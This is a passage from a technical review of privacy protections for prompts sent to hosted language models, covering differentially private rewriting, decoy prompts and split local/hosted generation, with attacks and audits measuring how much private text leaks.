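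The experiments measured how many words the rewritten question shared with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how well GPT-3.5 answered it. On multiple-choice questions that need common sense, paraphrasing with DP-Prompt left an overlap of 50 and an accuracy of 63%. DP-GTR lowered the overlap to 30 and the accuracy to 54%. Guessing among the five choices would give 20%. On questions about scanned documents, DP-GTR lowered the overlap from 57 to 44, while the answer score fell only from 46 to 43.

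These figures come from runs in which GPT-3.5 also wrote the paraphrases, so they share the drawbacks of DP-Prompt's results with that model. There is no usable ε, and the provider sees the original. The third step should also run locally, because otherwise the provider would receive a list of the words the sender wants to hide. Word overlap is a limited measure too, since a question can reveal an illness without repeating a word of the original.

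### Scrambling every character

Batan Arachchige and colleagues apply randomized response to every character except spaces, so they don't have to find the sensitive words. They expect the hosted model to restore common words from context but not rare ones, such as surnames and record numbers. Most readers can work out that "Pje2\$e c4pq a d&ctBr" means "Please call a doctor", but nobody can be sure whether "Ch%r\$y" was Chervy, Cherry or Charly.

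They tested this on 1,304 medical records in which annotators had marked names, places, phone numbers and similar details as sensitive. The last two columns show how many words GPT-4o mini restored exactly. The second and third columns follow from the formula for randomized response.

| ε per character | Characters left unchanged | Six-character words left unchanged | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
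|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 0.3% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 61% | 5% | 43% | 6% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 14% | 70% | 18% |
| 6 | 81% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| 7 | 92% | 61% | 92% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 98% | 97% | 91% |

Up to about $\varepsilon = 6$, the model restored sensitive words only slightly more often than a six-character word would survive by chance. It restored ordinary words much more often. A second repair attempt hardly helped, and almost all the additional words it recovered were ordinary. Full names were harder to recover than single names, and streets were harder to recover than cities.

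Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend $\varepsilon = 5.5$ with GPT-4o mini. At this setting, summaries of the restored records were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals. The formal guarantee is very weak, because the ε values for each character add up. Brandt's prompt has 156 characters without spaces, so its total ε is 858. In practice, the text is protected because rare words are hard to guess, but a provider with a list of its customers' names could guess them much better than GPT-4o mini.

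The method also protects the wrong parts of her prompt. About 10 of the 14 letters in "antidepressant" would survive, and the word follows "doctor" and "prescribed", so the model would almost certainly restore it. This would count as a success in the medical test, because diagnoses and drugs were not marked as sensitive. The word "two" would arrive intact only 38% of the time. If it lost two letters, the model could just as easily read it as "ten" or "six", which also fit the context. Randomized response hides whatever can't be guessed from context, including the details that make a request specific.

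There is no local restoration step either. If the hosted model turns "Brandt" into "Brent", the letter that comes back names Brent as the sender. To find and correct the mistake, Brandt's device would have to keep track of which words to check, as a redaction tool does.

### Hiding the real prompt among false ones

A sender can leave the prompt unchanged, submit it together with false ones, and ignore the extra replies. The answer to the real prompt is then as good as usual. For the question "What are the recommended restaurants in Britain?", the false prompts would name other countries.

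Every false prompt costs money, so SharedRequest spreads the cost over many users. It puts a third party, the noise sampler, between the users and the provider. Each user encrypts the private part ("Britain") so that only the provider can read it, and leaves the general question readable. The noise sampler groups users who ask the same question, adds plausible alternatives and shuffles everything. The provider answers the batch without learning who sent what, and masks each reply so that the noise sampler can't read it.

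With GPT-4o, answers to business questions scored 0.90 both with and without protection. The score was 0.85 when users first simplified their prompts so that more of them matched. Sharing cut the cost of the false prompts by a factor of up to 5.6. But the noise sampler and the provider could undo the protection by working together. The guarantee is also a relaxed form of DP that compares the private details only with the listed alternatives. In tests, classifiers scored up to 63% at separating real prompts from false ones, so the false prompts were fairly but not perfectly convincing.

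Brandt's message would be a poor fit, because few people send the same request with the same facts. The provider would also receive her real prompt in readable form, including her name.

Liu and colleagues' method, DP-SPD, needs no third party. The device keeps the beginning of the prompt, adds metric-DP noise to it, and has a small local model write several false endings. It then adds noise to the real and false endings, shuffles them and sends them all. Because the versions share a beginning, a server can save much of the work by processing it only once. In one test with 24 false endings, this reduced the time from 3.9 seconds to 1.0.

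On 1,000 real chatbot prompts, the protected answers scored exactly the same as unprotected ones at $\varepsilon = 3$. This suggests that the noise changed very little and that the false endings provided most of the protection. When GPT-4o mini tried to pick out the real ending, it succeeded more often than chance:

| False endings | Attacker picks the real one | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 23% | 10% |
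| 19 | 13% | 5% |
| 29 | 10% | 3% |

Where the prompt is split also matters. Brandt gives her name, age and salary at the beginning, so every version could contain them, protected only by the noise. Liu and colleagues suggest first finding the sensitive passages and moving them to the end.

### Sending only the answer

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) has a local model and a hosted model write the answer together. The user approves a public part of the prompt, and the hosted model receives only that part. For Brandt, this could be "Write to my landlord and ask for more time to pay". The private part stays with the local model.

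The hosted model returns a proposed continuation and its probabilities for various tokens. The device combines these probabilities with the local model's and chooses each token. When its choice differs from the proposal, it sends the answer so far to the hosted model, which continues from there. The provider therefore sees the finished letter, including "Nadia Brandt" and "two weeks", but not her salary or prescription unless the letter mentions them.

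Other ways of combining two models can leak information that the answer doesn't contain. In speculative decoding, the local model drafts a few tokens and the hosted model accepts or rejects them. Yuan and colleagues hid a six-digit code in a private document and had the local model read the document. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the server in rejected drafts.

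Their system, ADLER, can also limit what the answer reveals. It keeps a running total, in nats, of how far the private text has moved the answer from what the public part alone would have produced. ε is also measured in nats, but ADLER's guarantee is not DP. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, and a limit of 4 nats keeps the provider's chance of guessing it below about one in three.

On school mathematics problems with the numbers hidden from the provider, a local model with half a billion parameters solved 41% alone and 83% using ADLER with no limit. Uploading the whole problem gave 92%. With a limit of 16 nats or less, most of the benefit disappeared, because step-by-step solutions use the private numbers. In a simpler method, the hosted model wrote a program with blanks, and the device filled in the numbers and ran it. This solved 69% without revealing any of the numbers. ADLER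 needs token probabilities and the ability to continue generating from a given text, but hosted services offer only some of these functions.

### A common benchmark for redaction and noise

Most of these papers test their own method on their own tasks. Agyemang and colleagues compared several simpler techniques on 1,300 synthetic prompts in which they had marked 4,014 sensitive spans. The prompts fall into four groups: documents full of personal details, configuration files with passwords and keys, descriptions that identify someone without naming them, and company code.

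They tested redaction, rephrasing by a local model, and random word replacement. They also tested local routing, in which a model with 3 billion parameters answers simple requests on the device and sends only the rest. The table shows the percentage of marked spans that were at least partly visible to the provider:

| Protection | Personal details | Passwords and keys | Implied identity | Company code |
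|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| Redaction and DP noise (ε = 4) | 17.6% | 30.3% | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| Redaction and rephrasing | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Local routing | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| Routing, redaction and rephrasing | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

The combination's 0.6% leakage is mostly due to routing. The local model handled 94% of the prompts with personal details, and a prompt that stays on the device leaks nothing. In the prompts that were sent out, about a tenth of the marked details were still at least partly visible, not much better than with redaction and rephrasing alone. Agyemang and colleagues did not report how good the local model's answers were, so the low leakage may have come with considerably worse answers.

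The results for DP noise are little evidence about the methods described earlier, because the software replaces each eligible word with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 1.8% at $\varepsilon = 4$. In a prompt as long as Brandt's, that is less than one word on average. The formula is also for randomized response with only two possible words, so if the software picks replacements from a longer list, the true ε is higher than stated. Replacing words after redaction cannot bring back a name, so the rise from 15.3% to 17.6% is probably due to differences between runs.

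Redaction made the answers worse. A model compared answers to the original and redacted versions of 50 prompts containing personal details, and rated the answer to the original better in 39 cases (78%). Agyemang and colleagues describe the loss in quality as modest, but the test did not measure how much worse the answers were. A local model with 4 billion parameters wrote both sets of answers, and a stronger hosted model might handle placeholders better.

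All the percentages in the table come from counting matching strings. A span counts as partly visible if at least four consecutive characters from it appear in the outgoing text. If Brandt's sentence about the antidepressant were rephrased as "I am in treatment for low mood", the count would be zero, although the provider would still learn about her depression. The count can also be too high, since two unrelated sentences may share an ordinary word.

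This matters most for implied identity, as in a prompt about a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. Agyemang and colleagues therefore used a model to check whether 20 such prompts still identified the person. The answer was yes for 19 after redaction and for all 20 after redaction and rephrasing. Their guide for choosing a technique nevertheless lists leakage of at most 0.5% on implied identity for the full combination, which holds only if leakage is measured by exact matches.

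## Recovering the original text from a rewritten one, 2024 to 2026

A privacy budget limits what a rewritten text can reveal in the worst case, but it does not predict how many of Brandt's words a determined provider would recover. Starting in 2024, several groups measured this by attacking rewritten texts, mostly the output of word-replacement methods. They assumed the attacker knows the method and its budget, which is reasonable because such software is often public and the DP guarantee does not depend on keeping the method secret.

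### The best possible guess

Suppose Brandt's device uses SanText at $\varepsilon = 2$, and the vocabulary consists of just three medicines, with the same invented embeddings as before. The provider reads "painkiller". For each possible original, it multiplies how common the word is in such messages by the chance that SanText would turn it into "painkiller". The frequencies are invented too:

| Possible original | How common | Chance of becoming "painkiller" | Product | Share of the total |
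|---|---|---|---|---|
| painkiller | 50% | 64% | 0.320 | 79% |
| antidepressant | 20% | 22% | 0.045 | 11% |
| antibiotic | 30% | 13% | 0.039 | 10% |

By Bayes' rule, the last column is the probability of each original word given the word received, so the best guess is the word with the highest probability. That guess is wrong here, because Brandt wrote "antidepressant". Over many messages, guessing this way is right 65% of the time, and no other method can do better with the same information. Always guessing "painkiller" would be right 50% of the time.

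The surrounding words improve the guess. If the software leaves stopwords unchanged, as CusText+ does, the provider reads "prescribed an painkiller". The "an" rules out "painkiller" as the original, and the probability of "antidepressant" rises to 53%. If the rest of the received text is three times as likely in a message about an antidepressant as in one about an antibiotic, it rises to 77%. Writing $x$ for the original word, $y$ for the word received and $c$ for the received words around it,

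$$\Pr[x\mid y,c]\;\propto\;\Pr[x]\cdot\Pr[y\mid x]\cdot\Pr[c\mid x].$$

The DP theorem still holds, because the word's own budget limits only the middle factor. Seeing "painkiller" changed the odds between "painkiller" and "antidepressant" by a factor of 2.9, within the 7.4 that SanText's guarantee allows for these two words. The first factor is what the provider knew beforehand. The last depends on which words people usually use together, and its only formal limit is the combined budget of the surrounding words, which is usually huge and does not cover unchanged stopwords. A small budget for one word therefore gives little protection if the rest of the text makes that word easy to guess.

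### Attacks on SanText+ and CusText+

*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this calculation into two practical attacks. A real attacker does not know the exact word frequencies, so the attacker in the paper has 1,000 other sentences from the same dataset as the protected text. The context-free attack counts the words in this sample and applies Bayes' rule. It also adds a small constant to every frequency so that it can guess words missing from the sample.

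The contextual attack uses BERT to estimate how well each candidate fits the words around it. It scrambles every sample sentence 100 times and trains BERT to recognize when a candidate is the true original. It then multiplies the scores of the ten best candidates from the context-free attack by BERT's estimates. On one graphics card, this took under 25 minutes for 1,000 words.

With CusText+ at $\varepsilon = 4$, the contextual attack recovered 50.3% of the sensitive words in film-review sentences. It recovered 47.0% when it considered only the top candidate from the context-free attack, so context added little. An idealized attacker given the true word frequencies recovered 52.5%. Tong and colleagues report a 46.4% improvement over the best earlier attack, apparently a relative increase from about 34% to 50%.

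By CusText's formula, a word in a group of 20 stays unchanged at most 28% of the time at this budget, so the attack did far better than assuming that each received word was the original. This is probably because many groups contain one or two words that are much more common than the others. A word that is rare within its group, as "antidepressant" may well be, would be harder to recover.

The next table shows the results of the context-free attack on SanText+:

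| Text | ε = 2 | ε = 2.8 | ε = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 18% | 65% | 84% |
| Questions with paragraphs | 16% | 71% | 87% |
| News articles | 22% | 71% | 89% |

Recovery rises steeply over the same range of privacy budgets in which SanText's output became good enough to train a sentiment classifier. But many of the recovered words are probably ones that the software never changed. An older attack, which picks the candidate whose embedding is nearest to the received word's, did about as well at large budgets, and the nearest candidate is normally the received word itself.

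The attacks also need a suitable sample. With 200 sentences instead of 1,000, the contextual attack on CusText+ still recovered 47.3% of the words. But with film reviews as the sample for attacking the questions and paragraphs, the new attacks did only about as well as the older ones. A chat provider has an advantage because it holds millions of messages like the one it wants to read.

Researchers have since used recovery rates to judge other kinds of protection. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) applies both attacks to a rewriter that uses a local language model. The original and rewritten texts can differ in length, so the paper matches up their words first. Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared their character scrambling with word-level DP by counting how many sensitive terms a language model could restore. When both methods hid most of these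 terms, character scrambling produced summaries closer to those of the original text than word-level DP did. Microsoft's redaction tool, Presidio, also produced useful summaries, but it had only one fixed setting.

### Asking a language model for the original

A provider can also ask a language model to undo the noise. In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried this on 284 Wikipedia passages altered with calibrated multivariate perturbations. They prompted the model with one altered passage and its original, told it that it might have seen the original text before, and asked it to restore another passage.

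They counted an attack as successful if the model recovered at least one personal detail, such as a name, date or place, that was missing from the altered passage. The last column gives the average share of missing details that it recovered:

| Model | Success at ε = 12 / 8 / 4 | Details recovered at ε = 12 / 8 / 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% / 77% / 9% | 56% / 27% / 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91% / 65% / 6% | 47% / 17% / 0.7% |
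| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 82% / 60% / 6% | 32% / 12% / 0.6% |

The success rates overstate the attack's strength, since recovering a single date from a passage full of details counts as a success. The test also assumes that the original passages were in the models' training data. In a passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest, the noise had changed Copenhagen to Lewisham and the winning song of 2013, "Only Teardrops", to "episode three-inch", and GPT-4 restored both. It could hardly have worked out the song title from "episode three-inch", so it must have identified the contest.

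This suits Pang and colleagues' question of whether DP can protect information that was public when a model was trained and became private later. But Brandt's prescription was never on Wikipedia. A model could restore the name of her town or a large property company from what it learned in training, but it could not recover her illness that way.

In another experiment, closer to her situation, they trained smaller open models on thousands of pairs of altered and original texts, then tested them on Wikipedia passages the models had not seen. The largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, recovered 17.5% of the missing details at $\varepsilon = 12$, 8.5% at 8 and 0.5% at 4. It did no better on emails from its own training data (17.0%, 7.2% and 0.6%), so memorization seems to have contributed little. I expect current models to recover more at the higher values of $\varepsilon$, although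 at $\varepsilon = 4$ too little of the text may remain for any model to use.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered the original text from DP-Prompt's paraphrases only about 30% of the time. A low recovery rate indicates protection only if the details are missing from the rewritten text. In the Eurovision example, the paraphrase kept the city, the song and the singer, so there was little to recover. The low rate therefore does not mean that paraphrasing protected the passages better.

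### Reconstructing the text before release

Meisenbacher and colleagues objected in 2025 that Tong and colleagues had attacked only two closely related methods and had used BERT instead of a modern generative model. They also objected to giving every word the same privacy budget. A 200-word email then has ten times the total budget of a 20-word email, so the two do not have the same privacy guarantee.

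In their own experiments, they give every text in a dataset the same total budget, which is a base budget per word multiplied by the average text length. For emails, which averaged 77 words, a base budget of 10 gives a total of 770. A 40-word email has about 19 per word, while a 200-word email has about 4. Individual words therefore get weaker protection in short texts than in long ones, even though the guarantee for each whole text is the same.

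The tests covered SanText+, calibrated multivariate perturbations, the Mahalanobis method and 1-Diffractor. The last of these arranges the vocabulary in a line and replaces each word with another a random distance along it. The texts were Yelp reviews by ten authors, posts by 50 members of a mental-health forum and emails by 28 employees of Enron, a US energy company. For each altered text, a language model received three example rewrites with their originals and tried to reconstruct the original at the same length.

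The researchers then checked how well a classifier could identify the author. One attacker trained the classifier on original texts, while another trained it on texts that had gone through the same processing as the target. Each cell below gives the score before and after reconstruction with GPT-4o mini:

| Texts, method and base budget | Attacker trained on originals | Attacker trained on processed texts |
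|---|---|---|
| Emails, calibrated multivariate perturbations, ε = 10 | 12% / 23% | 28% / 26% |
| Reviews, calibrated multivariate perturbations, ε = 1 | 20% / 11% | 74% / 26% |
| Reviews, 1-Diffractor, ε = 0.1 | 47% / 59% | 88% / 81% |

Without any protection, the scores were 38% for emails and 95% for reviews. Reconstruction doubled the first attacker's score on the emails, probably because the repaired text looks more like the fluent writing the classifier was trained on. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, had almost the same effect. But for the reviews at $\varepsilon = 1$, reconstruction removed most of the traces the second attacker relied on.

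For example, the writer of one email had talked to Karen about a weekend in Bolinas and a birthday, and suggested dinner with David and Nina. At a base budget of 20, the noise left all these names unchanged, and GPT-4o mini used them to restore a readable message. At a base budget of 1, the altered email began "tabloid collingwood mules", and the model had so few real clues that it invented a story about celebrating Collingwood fans.

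This led Meisenbacher and colleagues to suggest that senders run the reconstruction themselves. They recommend choosing a low privacy budget, testing several language models, repairing the altered text with the best one and releasing only the result. The repair counts as post-processing, like the second pass that Meisenbacher and Matthes had tried with DP-BART and DP-Prompt. It cannot help a capable attacker, who could have run the same model on the unrepaired text, and it may remove clues the attacker would have used.

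The post-processing rule no longer preserves the guarantee if the three examples come from the sender's own private texts, because their content could appear in the output. The same is true if the best model is chosen by comparing its output with the private originals. Using public examples and public test texts avoids both problems. The repair should also run on the sender's device, because a hosted model would receive the unrepaired text and the clues in it.

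It is less clear how much the repair reduces the text's usefulness. Accuracy at sorting the mental-health posts into four topics often fell by about ten percentage points, but that is a difference of only about seven posts, because the test set had about 70. Sentiment scores for the Yelp reviews stayed near the score a classifier would get by always answering "positive". The problem is more obvious in Brandt's case, because a fluent letter about Collingwood fans would hide her identity very well but would not get her two more weeks.

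### The same numbers in many prompts

All these attacks work on one text at a time. If Brandt asks for help with several letters, a provider can combine them. Suppose her device adds fresh noise to her salary in each of $k$ prompts. If one noisy figure has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then averaging gives

$$\text{standard deviation of the average}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}},\qquad\text{total budget}=k\varepsilon.$$

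In the earlier metric-DP example, the noise had an average size of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 14,000. Averaging the noisy salaries from 16 prompts reduces the standard deviation to about 3,500. Over those 16 prompts, the limit on how much the noisy salaries can shift the odds between 80,000 and 85,000 rises from a factor of 1.6 to about 3,000. Averaging reveals less than this limit allows. A provider that knew the salary was one of these two figures would pick the right one about 76% of the time, compared with at most 62% after one prompt.

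Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leakage in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*. They simulated small firms, such as bakeries and machine shops, that repeatedly ask a hosted model about their prices and costs. Real firms keep these figures secret, so the researchers generated artificial firms with profit margins based on US tax statistics. The attacker is an honest-but-curious provider that knows how each disguise works, knows the typical prices and margins in each industry, and links a firm's prompts through its account.

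They tested four disguises. Two multiply the money amounts by secret factors between 0.1 and 10, one replaces numbers with others in the same order, and the fourth is the noise from the published Prεεmpt code. Each firm asked 16 questions about the same product, with fresh randomness every time. A guess counted as correct if it came within five percentage points of the true margin or within 10% of the true cost:

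| Disguise | Margins recovered after 1 / 16 prompts | Costs recovered after 1 / 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One secret factor for all amounts | 100% / 100% | 28% / 69% |
| A separate factor for each amount | 18% / 34% | 19% / 57% |
| Order-preserving substitution | 25% / 59% | 21% / 27% |
| Prεεmpt noise, ε = 2 | 19% / 51% | Up by 24 percentage points |

The provider would have guessed 20% of margins and 15% of costs correctly without looking at the prompts. When tested on a single prompt, the disguises seem to hide margins well, except for the single shared factor, which leaves the ratio of cost to price unchanged.

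The secret factors show clearly why more prompts help. If a cost appears as 50, the true value must lie between 5 and 500. If it appears as 200 in the next prompt, it must lie between 20 and 2,000, so only 20 to 500 remains possible. Li and colleagues proved that, for a cost shown in $n$ prompts, the expected width of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale is

$$\frac{2\ln(10/0.1)}{n+1}.$$

After one prompt, the highest possible cost is 100 times the lowest. After 16, it is typically only about 1.7 times the lowest.

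They also found a flaw in Prεεmpt's published code for altering amounts of money. The code chooses the range of possible outputs according to the size of the true amount, so it can turn 99 into 2 but never 100 into 2. Anyone who sees 2 can therefore rule out 100, and the code does not satisfy metric DP across such boundaries for any finite $\varepsilon$. Setting the range in advance would fix this. The growth over 16 prompts almost disappeared when the researchers made the output depend on the range alone, so the flaw explains little of that growth.

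The exact percentages apply only to these artificial firms, and the linked-prompt results come from 60 of them. The effect also varied with the size of the numbers. Prεεmpt protected bakery prices well over repeated prompts because it treated a price of a few dollars as if it could be anything up to 1,000, and so added noise much larger than the price. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the increase in recovered margins was only about eight points and was not statistically clear in a second sample of 60 firms.

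Reusing the same randomness across prompts largely solves the problem. When Li and colleagues kept the same order-preserving substitution for all 16 prompts, recovery of margins barely changed, from 23.9% to 24.4%. With fresh substitutions, the same attacker's recovery rose from 23.9% to 53.9%. Reuse means the provider sees only one disguised version of the numbers, however many prompts the firm sends. That version can still leak information. For example, scaling all the numbers by a single shared factor leaves the margins exposed.

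Software that collects usage statistics with local DP already stores one noisy answer and sends it again while the true value stays the same. Li and colleagues suggest doing the same in Prεεmpt but have not tested it. Brandt's device could draw one noisy salary, say 77,000, and use it in every letter. The budget for her salary would then stay at $\varepsilon$ until she got a raise and the device had to draw a new figure.

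## What a privacy budget is worth in practice, 2024 to 2026

Brandt could interpret the budget for her noisy salary because it covers a single number and she can compare the noise with the salary. A budget for text is harder to interpret, partly because it may cover a token, a sentence or a whole message.

### The unit behind the number

A privacy guarantee can look much stronger than it is when the unit it protects is too small. Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2024), in *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text*, studied this in translation models trained with DP. Such models usually learn from separate sentences, so the budget protects one sentence at a time. This is not enough when several sentences contain information about the same person, as when a customer gives a name in one line of a support chat and the agent repeats it in another.

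One of their datasets contains support chats of up to 99 utterances. A budget of 10 per utterance can therefore reach 990 for a whole chat. Even that figure overstates the protection, because DP training also has a failure probability δ. Going from one utterance to $k$ multiplies δ by $k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$, which is about $3\times10^{18}$ for 40 utterances at $\varepsilon = 1$. This raises a δ of $10^{-8}$ far above 1, where the guarantee rules nothing out.

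Vu and colleagues therefore tried treating each chat as a single training example, which left 355 examples instead of 13,380. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the model trained on single utterances scored 35 out of 100 on BLEU, while the models trained on whole chats translated badly. A membership inference attack found no personal details from the training chats in the whole-chat models trained with DP. This is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems, because the attack flags a sentence if the model's error on it is below a fixed threshold, and a model that has learned little makes large errors on everything. The arithmetic is a better argument for treating whole chats as single examples.

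### The same budget on different prompts

In *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, Carpentier, Zhao and colleagues (2024) scrambled texts with a variant of calibrated multivariate perturbations before asking models to summarize them. The same $\varepsilon$ could ruin one text and leave another very useful. Their example is an invented record for a woman named Emily Carter. At $\varepsilon = 100$, it begins "Rachel guiName, Born inApril 13, 1990. resideAt 482Maple Street in Springfield". The name has changed, but the street address is intact and the date of birth is off by one day. At $\varepsilon = 35$, the text is an unreadable string of fragments, some not in English.

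One proposal is to have a small local model predict whether a scrambled prompt will still get a useful answer. This avoided wasting up to 12% of the prompts. However, the prediction uses the original text, so the decision to send a prompt can reveal information about that text that $\varepsilon$ does not cover.

Carpentier and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 2019 experiments of Feyisetan and colleagues, who had published counts of how often each word came back unchanged. With an exact search for the nearest word, as the 2019 paper describes, most of the experiments returned the original word 99% of the time. Carpentier's team suspects the original software used a faster, approximate search. If so, a user who followed the published description and chose a recommended $\varepsilon$ could have sent almost the raw text.

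### An attacker with two candidates

*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* introduced a common test for rewriting methods in March 2026, the Text Distinguishability Audit (TeDA). It works as follows:

1. The auditors pick a text at random from a dataset, then a second text that is very different from it.
2. They choose one of the two at random and rewrite it.
3. An attacker sees the rewritten text and both candidates, and guesses which one was the source.
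4. The auditors repeat this 10,000 times and count the correct guesses.

One attacker is Qwen3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Another computes embeddings and picks the candidate closest to the rewritten text.

The audit estimates $\varepsilon$ from the success rate by turning around the formula for the ceiling from a 50% guess:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}}=\ln\frac{\hat p-\delta}{1-\hat p}.$$

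Here $\hat p$ is the lower end of a confidence interval for the attacker's success rate, and δ is zero for methods without a failure probability. A $\hat p$ of 50% gives an estimate of 0. If the attacker is right all 10,000 times, $\hat p$ is 99.95%, because the true success rate could still be slightly below 100%. This gives 7.54, the highest estimate the audit can produce. An estimate of 7.54 therefore means the attacker was always right, and the true privacy loss may be much larger.

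The audit covered flight questions (ATIS), voice commands (Snips), film-review sentences and company reviews from Trustpilot. It tested ADePT with the corrected noise, DP-BART, the GPT-2 paraphraser, DP-Prompt, DP-MLM and DP-ST at stated budgets of up to 2,500. It tested DP-ST only on the company reviews, because the software could not reliably extract triples from the other texts.

The estimates for ADePT and DP-BART stayed near zero, even at stated budgets of 1,000 or more. The three methods with budgets per token leaked far more, and DP-ST was in between. For example, a Boilerjuice customer wrote in a review that the company already had their user name and email address. At $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, DP-Prompt returned the sentence word for word, while ADePT returned "zoo retired results now package counts comeback such because".

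Part of this gap arises because ADePT's budget of 1,000 covers the whole text, while DP-Prompt's applies to each token. The token count also depends on the software. One voice command had 12 tokens in DP-Prompt and 8 in DP-MLM, so at 1,000 per token the totals were 12,000 and 8,000. But when the auditors converted all budgets for the flight questions to totals per sentence, the ranking stayed the same.

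### Where the protection came from

For ADePT and DP-BART, the auditors also let an attacker compare the sentence vectors before and after the noise. This attacker did better as the budget grew and came close to the ceiling for both methods. The noisy vector could still identify the source text, but the decoder did not carry that information into its output sentence. The low estimates at large budgets are therefore largely due to a poor decoder, and a better one would probably leak more.

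Changing the budget did not always have the expected effect either. DP-BART's output became harder to trace when the budget rose from 1,000 to 2,500. At 2,500, two unrelated reviews both came out as a notice beginning "The following is a rush transcript", probably because the decoder had memorized it. For the GPT-2 paraphraser, the estimate was about the same at every budget, so lowering $\varepsilon$ added no privacy that the audit could measure. Training on sentence pairs had biased the model so strongly toward certain openings that it gave "The" a 72% probability as the first word of a rewritten command to "listen to" some music.

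The methods that leaked least also did the most damage to the text. Classifiers trained on output from ADePT and DP-BART were much worse at recognizing commands and sentiment. Those trained on output from the token-level methods did better, but an attacker could infer the reviewers' gender more easily.

For a live prompt, this trade-off is even harsher. In its main setting, the audit tests whether a reader can distinguish two very different texts, such as Brandt's prompt and a request for a lasagne recipe. The hosted model must be able to distinguish them to write her letter, so any rewritten prompt that works must score close to the maximum. A high score therefore does not show that her prescription leaked. The auditors also tried pairs of similar texts, which is a fairer test of whether details survive. The estimates differed, but the ranking was the same.

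### Rewriting with and without the noise

The audit compares methods that use different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of DP. In *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024) used the same small Flan-T5 model to paraphrase blog posts in three ways, only the first of which has a DP guarantee: with DP-Prompt, with the same temperatures but without clipping the scores, and by sampling from the few most likely tokens without any DP calculation.

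The attacker in this table trained on paraphrased posts and tried to identify which of ten people had written each one.

| Sampling | Similarity to original | Perplexity | Author F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 1.00 | 41 | 0.66 |
| DP, ε = 25 per token | 0.59 | 8,770 | 0.03 |
| DP, ε = 100 | 0.81 | 928 | 0.53 |
| DP, ε = 250 | 0.83 | 905 | 0.57 |
| No clipping, temperature as for ε = 25 | 0.35 | 16,926 | 0.03 |
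| No clipping, temperature as for ε = 100 | 0.81 | 982 | 0.55 |
| Top 50 tokens, no DP | 0.71 | 816 | 0.43 |
| Top 3 tokens, no DP | 0.79 | 837 | 0.50 |

At $\varepsilon = 25$, DP stopped the attack, and clipping kept the paraphrases closer to the originals than using the same temperature without clipping, but the text was barely readable. At $\varepsilon = 100$ and above, clipping made almost no difference, and choosing among the top three tokens hid the authors slightly better. An attacker could guess the bloggers' age group as accurately from the paraphrases at $\varepsilon = 100$ as from the originals. In this range, users who insisted on DP would rule out simpler methods without gaining measurable privacy.

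*On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) makes a similar comparison with a new method, PrivFill. It removes one sentence at a time and has a model write a replacement from all the others, so a fact that appears in two sentences can survive. Brandt states her name only once, so it would probably disappear. Her request for a letter would probably disappear too, and the model would have to guess it from the rest.

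The table compares PrivFill with two DP methods. The classifier sorts BBC articles into five topics, and the attackers again trained on rewritten text.

| Method | News topic accuracy | Author F1, Yelp reviews | Author F1, emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 99% | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| DP-BART, ε = 500 | 47% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| DP-BART, ε = 1,000 | 89% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| DP-Prompt, temperature 1.5 | 29% | 0.19 | 0.08 |
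| DP-Prompt, temperature 1 | 88% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| PrivFill with noise, temperature 1.5 | 90% | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| PrivFill with noise, temperature 1 | 97% | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| PrivFill without noise | 98% | 0.67 | 0.18 |

PrivFill without noise kept the topics almost perfectly and wrote fluent text, but it left the Yelp reviewers easier to identify than any of the DP methods. Only DP-Prompt left the attacker doing little better than guessing on the Yelp reviews. Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that noise can give stronger protection in practice, but guarantees as weak as DP-BART's achieve DP only "in name".

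The budgets stated for DP-Prompt and PrivFill in this experiment are only 1.3 and 2 per token. Like the proof for the GPT-2 paraphraser, they assume scores between 0 and 1. Scores in that range would make the output close to random, but a classifier sorted some of it by topic with 97% accuracy. The true budgets are probably 137 and 206, the values without rescaling. The noise still hid who wrote the texts, but a bound of $e^{206}$ per token is too weak to be a reason to trust it.

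Newer models have improved rewriting without DP. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model describe an author's tone, vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length from five samples, then rewrite the author's texts without those habits. On the same ten bloggers, the F1 score of an attacker trained on original posts fell from 0.66 to 0.26, and perplexity hardly changed (from 41 to 42). On a set of Google reviews, the score of an attacker trained on rewritten text fell from 0.77 to 0.35.

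Part of the advantage over the 2024 results must come from the stronger model. A different model of similar size only reduced the bloggers' score to 0.49. Just asking Llama for a neutral style worked about as well as giving it the profile. Khan and colleagues tried to hide who wrote a text while preserving what it says. That would help an anonymous blogger, but Brandt gives her name and wants to hide some of the content.

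### What happens to the style

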